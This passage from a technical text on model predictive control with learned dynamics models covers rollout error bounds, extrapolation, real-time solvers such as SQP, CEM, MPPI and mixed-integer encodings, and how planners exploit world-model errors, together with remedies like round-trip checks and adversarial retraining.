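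A linear model can be more accurate than a neural network. Champneys and colleagues compared the two on a positioning drive with friction, where the better linear model had an error of 5.5 mm and the six neural networks had errors of 74 to 220 mm. They deliberately did little tailoring, and specialised networks from other studies reached 2.6 to 4.6 mm. Because a linear model is easy to fit, a designer should test one as a check before relying on a network.

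### How errors grow along a rollout

The growth of errors in a rollout follows from two quantities: the one-step error and the model's Lipschitz constant. Let x(k) be the plant's true state and x̂(k) the model's prediction, both under the same inputs, and let e(k) = |x(k) − x̂(k)|. The plant moves to g(x(k), u(k)) and the model to f(x̂(k), u(k)). Adding and subtracting f(x(k), u(k)) gives

e(k+1) ≤ |g(x(k), u(k)) − f(x(k), u(k))| + |f(x(k), u(k)) − f(x̂(k), u(k))|.

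The first term is the one-step error at the true state. Let ε be an upper bound on it. The second term is at most L·e(k), where L is the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. Hence

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

Since the rollout starts at the measured state, e(0) = 0. The bound is then ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After N steps it is

e(N) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(N−1)) = ε(L^N − 1)/(L − 1),

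or simply Nε if L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Steps N | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1 over any horizon. With L = 1.1, it grows exponentially, and better training only delays the growth. If the one-step error is cut to a tenth, the bound reaches 0.57 after about 43 steps instead of 20.

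The formula gives a worst-case bound, which can be much too large. In Somalwar and colleagues' two-variable plant, both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every error eventually fades, but a single step can multiply an error by 1.53. A linear model with these dynamics therefore has L = 1.53, and the formula gives about 93 after 20 steps. Summing the effects of past errors using the actual powers of the system matrix gives a bound of about 0.64.

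Measured errors can also grow faster than they would if one-step errors simply added up. In the drone results, the physical model's attitude error increases about 230-fold from one prediction step to 50, because an error in angular velocity changes the predicted attitude at every later step. The blended network's error increases 31-fold.

Robust controllers use such bounds to tighten the limits they plan against. But the derivation requires ε to bound the model's error along the plant's true path under the planned inputs. If a new plan takes the plant outside the training data, the formula still gives 0.57, calculated from a value of ε that no longer applies. If the derivation instead adds and subtracts g(x̂(k), u(k)), ε must bound the error along the predicted path, and L is replaced by the plant's own Lipschitz constant, which is usually unknown.

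An average test error also cannot be used in place of ε. If a model predicts 9,999 samples perfectly and has an error of 1 on the remaining one, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01.

### Outside the training data

A network returns a prediction for any input, even one far from its training data, and the form of that prediction depends largely on the activation function. The ReLU function, max(0, z), consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along any straight line away from the data, its output eventually passes its last bend and continues with a constant slope. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the output of a tanh network generally settles at a constant value. If the network predicts the change in the state, that predicted change becomes constant.

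Suppose a network learns air drag, which grows with the square of speed, from data between 0 and 3 m/s. In suitable units, the drag is 9 at 3 m/s and 36 at 6 m/s. A ReLU network that matches the drag and its slope exactly at 3 m/s, and has no bends beyond that speed, predicts 27 at 6 m/s. A tanh network that levels off just above 3 m/s predicts about 9. Both could have almost no error on test data below 3 m/s. Real networks can do worse, since the data only loosely determine the slope at 3 m/s.

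LSTMs and GRUs have a similar limit. Their output is a linear function of a vector whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, so they cannot predict a temperature outside a range fixed by their weights.

The Silverbox benchmark, a circuit that imitates a spring whose stiffness changes with displacement, can be used to measure how errors grow during extrapolation. *Equation discovery with Bayesian tree-adjoining grammars* (2026) describes a training recording with a constant input amplitude and another recording with a random input whose amplitude rises steadily to 3 V. Champneys and colleagues report errors on the rising record with and without the part that requires extrapolation. The GRU's error was 0.95 mV without that part and 2.80 mV on the full record. The LSTM's rose from 0.96 to 2.68 mV. The full-record figures include the easier part, so the errors during extrapolation alone were higher.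 Larger signals account for some of the increase, since a linear model's error also rose, from 6.6 to 14.4 mV.

Polynomial models should suit this circuit because its nonlinearity is cubic, but not all of them extrapolated well. One polynomial state-space model in the same comparison had an error of only 0.26 mV on the full record, while the error of a simpler polynomial NARX model rose from 0.57 to 2.25 mV.

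Ordinary test sets seldom reveal this problem, because they usually come from the same experiment as the training data. If a designer picks test samples at random from a recording with a high sampling rate, almost every one is nearly identical to a training sample. Busetto and colleagues avoid this by holding out an entire type of flight. However, the top speed in the held-out data is 3.06 m/s, barely above the 3.02 m/s in the training flights, and the largest acceleration and tilt are smaller than in training. The test therefore measures performance on a new path at speeds similar to those in the training data.

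### Why better predictions need not give better control

A prediction loss weights each error by its size and by how often it occurs in the data. But a controller depends mainly on how the predictions differ between inputs, so an error that shifts the predictions for all plans equally may do little harm, while a small error in the predicted effect of an input can do serious harm.

A model can do better on the usual test, one-step prediction error, and still give worse control. Suppose the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) is recorded under the controller u(k) = −1.5x(k), with a random signal of typical size 0.01 added to the input. The model x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) ignores the input, yet its typical one-step error on these data is only 0.01. A second model, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + 0.05, has the right dynamics but a constant offset, so its error is 0.05 at every step, five times as large. An MPC controller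 with the first model predicts that the state will shrink without any input and, because inputs are penalized, applies none. The real state then doubles at every step. A controller that uses the second model to aim for zero brings the state to −0.05 and holds it there.

Data with more excitation would reveal the first model's errors. But even with good data, the model that forecasts more accurately doesn't always give better control, as the linear experiments of Somalwar and colleagues show. When the whole state was measured, their direct predictor forecast less accurately than the one-step model trained on a multi-step loss. Yet as the data grew, the control cost approached the optimum faster with the direct predictor. Pagi and Sorek found a similar mismatch with neural networks for the pole on a cart, where better forecasts came with slightly worse control.

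Designers need to test the controller in closed loop as well as testing the model. Closed-loop trials show whether the optimiser tends to choose inputs for which the model is wrong, which a fixed set of recorded inputs cannot show.

### What replanning corrects

Each new measurement resets e(0) to zero, so the error of 0.57 that the rollout reaches after 20 steps does not build up in the executed motion. Frequent replanning corrects for both disturbances and prediction errors that matter only late in the horizon, so a controller can work well with a model whose long simulations are poor.

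Replanning cannot correct an error that affects the first input of every plan. The controller whose model predicts that the input has no effect will apply zero again at each new measurement. A constant offset also recurs in every plan and leaves the plant slightly off target. A new measurement does not help with parts of the state that no sensor measures. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' simulations with a partly hidden state, the controllers replanned at every step with a horizon of 20, and only those built on the direct multi-step predictor stabilised the plant.

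Some mistakes also become irreversible before the measurements reveal them. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, and its model assumes that the brakes can slow it at 8 m/s² when they can only reach 5 m/s². The model predicts a stopping distance of 25 m, but the true distance is 40 m. If the controller brakes as late as the model allows, it starts 15 m too late, even with accurate measurements of position and speed at every instant. Replanning after that can't do better than full braking, and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

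## How is an optimisation with a network inside it solved in real time?

Replanning helps only if each new plan is ready before the next sampling instant. The solver may have many seconds for a chemical reactor, but only 10 to 20 milliseconds for a drone that needs 50 to 100 new inputs per second. A neural network makes this deadline harder to meet because it takes time to evaluate and makes the planning problem nonconvex.

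A one-step example shows the effect of nonconvexity. Suppose a motor starts at position 0 and does not move until its input exceeds 0.5, and a network with a single ReLU unit has learned this dead zone:

x(1) = 2 max(0, u − 0.5).

The target position is 1, the input must lie between −1 and 1, and the cost is (x(1) − 1)² + 0.1u². At u = 0 the cost is 1. Any small change in u raises it, since the motor still does not move and the input term grows. At u = 0.98 the cost is about 0.10. A solver that starts at u = 0 and follows the slope of the cost stays there, because u = 0 is a local optimum, better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A large network can create many such points.

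Evaluating the model takes longer because most solvers need its derivatives as well as its predictions. In *Real-time Neural MPC*, Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) count 40 evaluations of the network and 80 of its derivatives for each update of the plan, using the classical Runge–Kutta method and a horizon of ten steps.

### Sequential quadratic programming and the real-time iteration

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) starts from a guessed plan, with states x̂(k) and inputs û(k), and improves it by solving a series of convex problems. Each iteration has four steps:

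1. Evaluate the model and its derivatives at every point of the current plan.
2. Replace the model by its linear approximation, Δx(k+1) = AₖΔx(k) + BₖΔu(k) + dₖ. Here Δx and Δu are changes to the plan, Aₖ and Bₖ contain the derivatives, and dₖ = f(x̂(k), û(k)) − x̂(k+1) is the amount by which the guess disagrees with the model.
3. Approximate the cost by a convex quadratic and the limits by linear inequalities, and solve the resulting quadratic programme for the changes.
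4. Add the changes to the plan.

The solver repeats these steps until the changes become negligible. The result depends on the starting guess. In the motor example, the linear approximation at u = 0 has zero slope, so SQP stops there. Starting from u = 0.6, it reaches the best input in one iteration.

Iterating to convergence often takes too long for a fast plant. The real-time iteration scheme therefore performs only one SQP iteration per sample, starting from the previous sample's plan, so the plan keeps improving over successive samples. It splits each iteration into two phases. In the preparation phase, before the new measurement arrives, the computer evaluates the derivatives and sets up the quadratic programme. In the feedback phase, it inserts the measured state, solves the programme and sends the first input to the plant.

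Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024), in *L4acados*, compared this shortcut with full convergence on a simulated miniature race car with 30 samples per second. With an exact physical model, one iteration took 5.9 ms on average and full convergence 92 ms. The average driving cost was 3.4 with both methods, and the car completed 20.3 laps with one iteration and 20.8 with full convergence. Adding a correction learned by a Gaussian process, a statistical regression that also estimates its own uncertainty, raised the computing times to 12 ms and 239 ms. Only 2.4 of the 12 ms came after the measurement. The team slowed the simulation down so that the converged solver could keep up. On a real car, its plans would have arrived several samples late, so the comparison favours full convergence.

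With only a single iteration, the car sometimes crossed the controller's soft limit inside the track edge, even when the controller used the exact model. Lahr and colleagues attribute this to incomplete convergence and to delays in the simulator, and they keep an extra safety margin for such errors.

### Real-time Neural MPC: moving the network out of the solver

Engineers used to write a network's layers directly into the solver's modelling software, which differentiates formulas well but has no fast routines for large networks. The earlier real-time controllers that Salzmann and colleagues list used networks with at most three small layers and ran on laptop or desktop processors.

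Salzmann and colleagues used the fact that SQP needs the network only near the current plan. At every sample, a machine-learning library computes the network's values and derivatives for the whole horizon in one parallel batch. The solver receives only the resulting numbers and works with the local approximation

f_θ(x, u) ≈ f_θ(x̂, û) + J·(x − x̂, u − û),

where J is the matrix of derivatives. The solver's own work then no longer depends on the size of the network. The approximation introduces a small error, because all four Runge–Kutta evaluations within a step share one linearisation. In drone simulations, tracking errors stayed within about a millimetre of those with the network written into the solver. For a network with five layers of 128 units, the average solution time fell from 179 ms to 3.2 ms.

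A separate test measured speed alone, using a trivial plant, a ten-step horizon and networks whose output the team had forced to zero. These are the control rates on an embedded computer small enough to fly on a drone:

| Network | Inside the solver, CPU | Outside the solver, CPU | Outside the solver, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 16 units | 403 Hz | 148 Hz | 109 Hz |
| 2 layers of 128 | 20 Hz | 135 Hz | 107 Hz |
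| 5 layers of 128 | 6 Hz | 102 Hz | 84 Hz |
| 12 layers of 512 | 2 Hz | 67 Hz | 61 Hz |
| 20 layers of 512 | below 1 Hz | 11 Hz | 46 Hz |

The old approach is faster for the smallest network. At a required rate of 50 Hz, the new approach allowed two-layer networks 60 times larger on the CPU and over 4,000 times larger on the graphics processor (GPU). Salzmann and colleagues measure size by the square of the layer width, so 4,000 times larger means about 63 times as many units per layer.

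In real flight on a circle at up to 10 m/s, adding a neural network's learned correction to a purely physical model reduced a drone's mean position error from 321 mm to 59 mm. On a figure of eight at up to 14 m/s, the error fell from 359 mm to 117 mm. When the same network ran inside the solver, planning took so long that the drone crashed on both paths.

The two headline figures come from different experiments. The network that flew had only three layers of 32 units, so the 82% doesn't measure the benefit of very large models. A Gaussian process with 20 support points kept the error to 66 mm on the circle, but its error on the figure of eight was 260 mm. In one simulated test, the error was 14 mm with four layers of 64 units and 18 mm with five layers of 128. The work was a turning point because it removed solution time as the main limit on network size, but it didn't settle how large a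 network a given plant needs.

Lahr and colleagues later removed the approximation error with their software, L4acados, which adds the learned correction after the integration step instead of inside it. The linearisation it passes to the solver is then exactly the one SQP would compute, provided the solver's quadratic cost uses no second derivatives of the model. On a full-size car making a lane change at 30 km/h, a controller with a Gaussian process correction took 8.2 ms to compute each plan, within the 20 ms available.

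### Sampling: CEM and MPPI

Sampling methods need no derivatives, only rollouts. The cross-entropy method (CEM) works as follows:

1. Choose a mean and a standard deviation for every input in the plan.
2. Draw many input sequences from these normal distributions.
3. Roll each sequence out through the model and add up its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest sequences, called the elites, and set the means and standard deviations to those of the elites.
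5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then apply the first input of the final mean.

CEM can escape the motor's dead zone if its sampling standard deviation is large enough. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one sample in six exceeds 0.5, and nearly all of these have a lower objective value than u = 0. If the planner draws 300 samples and keeps the best tenth, the next round centres on inputs that move the motor. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically no sample would exceed 0.5, and CEM would fail just as SQP does.

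Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replaces the selection in step 4 by a weighted average. Sequence i, with cost Jᵢ, receives a weight proportional to

exp(−(Jᵢ − J_min)/λ),

where J_min is the lowest cost in the round. The temperature λ sets how strongly the average favours cheap sequences. For costs of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. With λ = 0.1 the cheapest sequence receives practically all the weight. TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning system that plans in a latent world model, combines the two ideas. It draws 512 sequences, keeps 64 and averages them by weight, in six rounds for most tasks. Each plan starts from the previous one, shifted by a step.

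Averaging can fail when good plans differ qualitatively. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into the obstacle.

With 300 samples per round and 30 rounds, CEM needs 9,000 rollouts per plan, or 90,000 model evaluations over a ten-step horizon. A GPU can process all the rollouts in a round in parallel. But each round depends on the results of the previous one, and each step of a rollout depends on the previous state, so 300 evaluations (30 rounds of ten steps) must still run in sequence. On parallel hardware, the number of sequential evaluations affects planning time more than the total number does.

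### Dream-MPC: gradients in a latent space

A latent world model is differentiable, so a planner can also use its gradients to optimise actions. Earlier gradient-based planners usually did worse than sampling. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) improved on those earlier planners by starting from the proposals of a policy, a network trained to choose actions directly.

At each sample, the policy generates five three-step action sequences in the latent space, and the planner blends each with the actions it optimised at the previous sample. The objective for each sequence is the predicted rewards plus an estimate of the reward beyond the horizon, minus a penalty that grows when several value-estimating networks disagree. The planner takes one gradient step on each sequence to increase this objective, then applies the first action of the best sequence.

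Dream-MPC takes 15 model evaluations per plan, compared with 9,216 for the MPPI planner of TD-MPC2. Yet on a desktop GPU it was barely faster, taking 18.2 ms per action to swing up a two-link pendulum, compared with 18.8 ms for MPPI with the same world model. In another set of tests, a version built on the world model Dreamer took 75 evaluations and 45 ms, while the CEM planner PlaNet took 120,000 evaluations and 31 ms. Spieler and Behnke note that a missing batch operation in their software slows the gradient computation. The smaller number of evaluations could matter more on embedded computers, which they did not time.

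Gradient steps can refine a good plan but rarely find one, so the quality of Dream-MPC's plans depends heavily on the policy that proposes them. Over 24 simulated tasks, Dream-MPC's mean score was 20.5% higher than BMPC's, a system that trains its policy to imitate an MPPI planner and then plans with MPPI. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC averaged 433 on one group of tasks, against 657 for MPPI and 367 for the policy alone. On a humanoid running task, Dream-MPC's score fell from 531 to 7 when random proposals replaced the policy's, even with 512 sequences and five gradient steps.

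A planner that maximises predicted reward may also pick actions that the model wrongly predicts will be rewarded, a problem covered in the next section. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns and found only small gaps, which they attribute to the short horizon and to replanning. They checked this only on the pendulum task, using the Dreamer version.

### Exact methods: one binary variable per unit

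Because a ReLU unit is either off or on, a solver can represent the network exactly by giving each unit a binary variable σ. If the unit's input a always lies between l < 0 and h > 0, its output z equals max(0, a) when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a − l(1 − σ), z ≤ hσ.

Setting σ = 0 forces z = 0, and setting σ = 1 forces z = a. Once the binaries are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so with a quadratic cost the problem is a convex quadratic programme. The motor example has one unit, so it has two such programmes. Their lowest costs are 1 and 0.10, which proves that u = 0.98, the input that gives 0.10, is the best.

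Every step of the horizon needs its own copy of the binaries, so a network of 50 units over 10 steps has 500 binaries and 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) combinations. To avoid trying them all, branch-and-bound solvers let some binaries take fractional values, which gives a convex problem and a lower bound on the cost. They then discard any group of combinations whose bound exceeds the cost of a plan already found. If time runs out, the cost of the best plan found exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between that cost and the lowest remaining bound.

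The largest problem that a solver can finish in real time depends on the weights and the bounds as well as the number of binaries. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, kept a simulated car in its lane using a 12-unit network and a five-step horizon. This takes 60 binaries for the network, plus some that describe the safe region. A desktop computer solved the problem in 7.4 ms on average, well within the 100 ms available. Larger problems can take far longer. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), a solver working on a production-planning problem with shallow networks still had optimality gaps of 4.7% to 7.5% after an hour. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) reports times that grow exponentially with the number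 of layers and units, though for offline checks of a controller. *Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems modelled by deep neural networks* (2024) concludes that the approach scales poorly to large networks and real-time use. Tens of binaries are therefore realistic for a fast plant, but a solver may not finish in time with 500.

One remedy is to shrink the network. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023) removes ReLU units until few enough remain to find a global solution efficiently. It takes the bounds l and h from recorded data. As a useful side effect, any plan that would push a unit outside its recorded range becomes infeasible. Li and colleagues instead calculate the bounds from all permitted states and inputs, so the encoding excludes no permitted plan.

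### Convex problems from lifted linear models

A linear Koopman model avoids the search over binaries, since planning with it is a convex quadratic programme. Repeated substitution in the dynamics of the lifted state z gives

z(k) = Aᵏz(0) + Aᵏ⁻¹B u(0) + … + B u(k−1),

so every predicted state is a linear function of the inputs plus a known constant, and the inputs are the programme's only unknowns. Two inputs over 20 steps give 40 unknowns, however long z is.

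Bilinear Koopman models make the optimisation non-convex. Pagi and Sorek's bilinear controller repeatedly linearises the problem and solves it, limiting how far each input may move in each round. It accepts the new plan only if the cost under the full bilinear model does not rise, and otherwise halves that limit. Under standard assumptions, this converges to a point where no small permitted change lowers the cost to first order, though this may be only a local optimum.

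### Speed, local optima and certificates

| Method | Work per plan | Local optima | What it certifies about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQP to convergence | several quadratic programmes | can get stuck | first-order optimality; limits hold |
| Real-time iteration | one quadratic programme | can get stuck | nothing at a single sample |
| CEM, MPPI | often thousands of rollouts | escapes some | nothing about optimality |
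| Dream-MPC | five rollouts with gradients | depends on the policy | nothing about optimality |
| Binary encoding | exponential in the worst case | none | global optimum, or a bound on the gap |
| Linear Koopman | one quadratic programme | none | global optimum |

The methods also differ when no permitted plan exists. The exact and convex solvers can prove that there is none, and the controller must then switch to a backup. If CEM finds no permitted plan, there may be none, or it may have drawn too few samples. CEM's final mean may also break a limit that every elite satisfies, and the planner detects this only if it rolls out the mean as well.

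All these certificates apply to the model, and a stronger optimiser can do more harm if the model is wrong. A gradient method that starts near the last plan may never reach a distant region where the network predicts an impossibly low cost, but a global solver will find that region if the constraints allow it. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* therefore treats global optimisation as worthwhile only if the model performs reasonably everywhere.

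## Why does planning steer towards the model's mistakes?

A planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost. Some of them are good, but others look good only because the model underestimates their cost. When a planner chooses plans of the second kind, researchers call it model exploitation. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* as a frequent problem in planning with learned models. It helps explain how a model can pass every test on recorded data, which samples its errors more or less at random, and still fail under a planner, which selects for errors that lower the predicted cost.

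### Selection bias

The bias appears even if the model is right on average. Suppose a planner compares plans that all have the same true cost, and the model's error for each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one whose cost the model underestimates most. The expected underestimate is about 1.5σ with 10 plans, 2.9σ with 300 (a common sample size for one round of CEM) and 3.8σ with 9,000. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

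If all plans are equally good, the bias only makes the true cost higher than predicted. It does harm when poor plans outnumber good ones. For example, one good plan might have a true cost of 1 and 299 poor plans a true cost of 3. If σ is 0.2, the lowest predicted cost among the poor plans is about 2.4, and the planner chooses the good plan. If σ is 1, the lowest predicted cost among them is about 0.1, and the planner usually chooses a poor plan. With only nine poor plans and σ still at 1, their lowest predicted cost is about 1.5, and the planner chooses the good plan more often than not.

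*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If the errors have mean zero, are independent of the true costs and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected true cost of the plan chosen from N candidates exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N). This bound is proportional to σ but grows slowly with N, so a more accurate model helps more than a smaller search. σ only has to measure how the errors differ between plans, because an error shared by all plans does not change which one is chosen.

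In practice, σ is larger for plans unlike the training data, which steers the planner away from the data. Suppose 270 of 300 equally good plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other 30 do not resemble it and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest underestimate is about 0.6 among the 270 and about 2.0 among the 30, so the planner nearly always picks one of the 30 unfamiliar plans.

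Real planners depart from this calculation in two ways. Similar plans have similar errors, so 300 samples give fewer than 300 independent chances of a large underestimate. But CEM also resamples around its elites, so once one round has found a region where the model underestimates the cost, the next round draws more samples from it.

### What a gradient planner follows

Planners that use gradients can move into such regions directly. Let the optimism ε(a) of a plan a be its true cost minus its predicted cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the direction in which a gradient planner changes the plan as

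−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a).

The first term on the right lowers the true cost, and the second raises the optimism. Once the plan is good enough that the first term is small, further steps mostly follow the second.

Liu and colleagues observed this with a world model for a simulated walking robot in a maze. They executed plans from 720 saved states and measured how far the robot ended from its subgoal in the latent space. This true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, but had risen to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the average gap between the true and predicted errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

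The same model was still useful for comparing plans it had not helped to optimise. At 300 states, the team executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.41 for action sequences from the training recordings and 0.28 for proposals from a separate network. For plans produced by gradient search, it was −0.03, no better than chance. Testing a model on recorded plans therefore gives only weak evidence of how it will rank optimised ones.

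### The round-trip study

Researchers had described CEM as comparatively robust to model errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing CEM's plans at every stage of the search. In the title, they compare a plan that exploits model errors to an adversarial example, such as an image optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels it.

Their main case is DINO-WM on Wall, a simulated task in which a point must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. On each of 148 problems, they ran the released CEM planner for 30 iterations of 300 samples. After every iteration, they executed the planner's current mean plan in the simulator from the original starting state, without replanning.

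The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. In a search of 60 iterations, it ended at 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost of the same plans rose after iteration 11. The team also executed 50 candidates from single iterations to compare their predicted and true cost differences. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

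Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In the table, "lost" is the share of problems that a plan from an earlier iteration solved but the final plan did not. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate, first for the planner alone and then with a repair described below.

| Model | Task | Planner | Lost | Alone | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
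| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
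| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

(For MPPI, the "lost" column refers to the mean plan and the success rates to a sampled plan, which is what the released planner executes.)

In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This measure somewhat overstates the damage, because the planner had 30 chances to succeed, one after each iteration, and some successes came by luck. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, CEM's final plans failed on 16% of the problems it had solved earlier, but its overall success rate fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%. On Wall, the overall rate fell by 17 percentage points.

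The Wall result, the worst in the study, comes from an error in the training data that CEM exploited, rather than from a gap in the data. In the released data, the point moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, and the failing plans use actions that are too large. Its validation error still looked normal. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and its lost share fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels barely helped. Four of the seven affected combinations are on Wall, but the team corrected the labels only for DINO-WM with CEM. No such error explains the losses on Cube and Reacher.

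### Why limits and detectors catch so little

Clipping every action to the range found in the training data raised CEM's success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 and cut the lost share from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions were out of range, clipping left the lost share at 16% and slightly lowered success. Each action in these failing plans is within the training range, but the model mispredicts the sequence as a whole.

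Another remedy is to reject plans that look out of distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several scores by how often they rank a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would be right half the time. The distance from the predicted final state to its nearest neighbour in the training data was right 47% of the time on Wall and 46% on Cube. The best of the other OOD scores reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. The size of the planned actions was a slightly better guide on Wall, at about 61%, but no better than guessing on Cube.

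The scores based on predictions fail because the planner searches for actions whose predicted future ends near the goal, and the goal is a familiar image. The predicted end of a failing plan therefore looks as ordinary as that of a successful one. The state the plant will actually reach is the unusual one, and no score can use it before the plan runs.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

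The repair in the table, which Tian and colleagues call the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the predicted states. A small network g, trained on real recordings, estimates which action led from one latent state to the next. The planner then applies g to the predicted states and adds a penalty if the estimate differs from the planned action.

These world models predict one state per block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. In TwoRoom, a task much like Wall, a network given the two states could predict the sum of the five actions almost perfectly but the individual actions no better than by guessing their average. The check therefore compares only sums. If s(k) is the sum of the planned actions in block k and ẑ(k) is the predicted state at its start, the penalty is the average over all blocks of

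|g(ẑ(k), ẑ(k+1)) − s(k)|².

Suppose the actions in a block add up to 10 units to the right, but moving between two states like the predicted ones took 6 units in the training data. That block adds (10 − 6)² = 16 to the penalty. The planner rescales the penalty at every iteration so it stays comparable to the predicted cost.

With the check, CEM's success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76 without any correction of the labels, and on Cube it rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The check doesn't require retraining the world model, and it added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. Simpler remedies improved success less. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, and penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 0.61 on Wall. Checking individual actions instead of sums of actions gave 0.64 on Wall and 0.71 on Cube.

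However, the check lowered success in five of the six combinations that had lost few problems. The largest drop was from 0.67 to 0.52, for JEPA-WM on Push-T. Tian and colleagues recommend the check only where their test, which takes about 50 problems, finds a high lost share. The planner also optimises against the check. When the researchers doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, which suggests that a longer search finds errors that the check also misses.

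### Retraining the model

Instead of changing the planner, a designer can retrain the model where the planner tends to go. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for gradient-based planning with DINO-WM. Their first method, online world modelling, repeats four steps:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory and let the planner find actions that connect them.
2. Execute these actions in the simulator.
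3. Add the planned actions and the states they really led to to the training data.
4. Train the model further on the new data.

This trains the model on the true outcomes of the plans it was wrong about. It requires a simulator, or a plant that can tolerate bad plans.

Their adversarial method needs neither. For each recorded step from latent state z under action a to the next state z′, it looks for small changes δ_z and δ_a that most increase the prediction error, and trains the model to keep even this error small:

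minimise over the weights: the maximum over δ_z and δ_a of |f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′|².

One gradient calculation gives an approximate worst case, so training needs only about twice the usual number of gradient computations.

The table shows the percentage of 50 problems solved with replanning:

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
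|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

After adversarial retraining, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the computing time. Retraining also raised the success rate without replanning, from 54% to 82% on Push-T, from 24% to 70% on PointMaze and from 10% to 34% on Wall. On two further tasks, the gradient planner with the retrained model matched CEM at pushing a rope and did slightly worse at pushing a pile of particles.

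Online retraining helped only on PointMaze. On Push-T, the model's error was no longer larger on the planner's trajectories than on expert ones after retraining, as intended, but the success rate stayed at 76%. This suggests that these errors were not the main obstacle on Push-T. Agrawal and colleagues also hypothesised that the predicted cost has too many flat regions and local optima for a gradient planner, and they show that adversarial retraining makes the cost smoother. Adversarial retraining may therefore help as much by making optimisation easier as by reducing the planner's exploitation of model errors.

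The adversarial method also adds no information about the plant, because the target z′ is the recorded outcome of the original action. The model therefore learns to give the same prediction for slightly different actions. This is reasonable only if the changes are small, and the team found that large changes to the latent state could significantly degrade performance.

A model can also keep learning during control. *Active Learning of Discrete-Time Dynamics for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses the latest prediction errors to update the last layer of a robot's network at every control step. This corrects errors along the path the robot takes, but gives no direct evidence about plans it has not executed.

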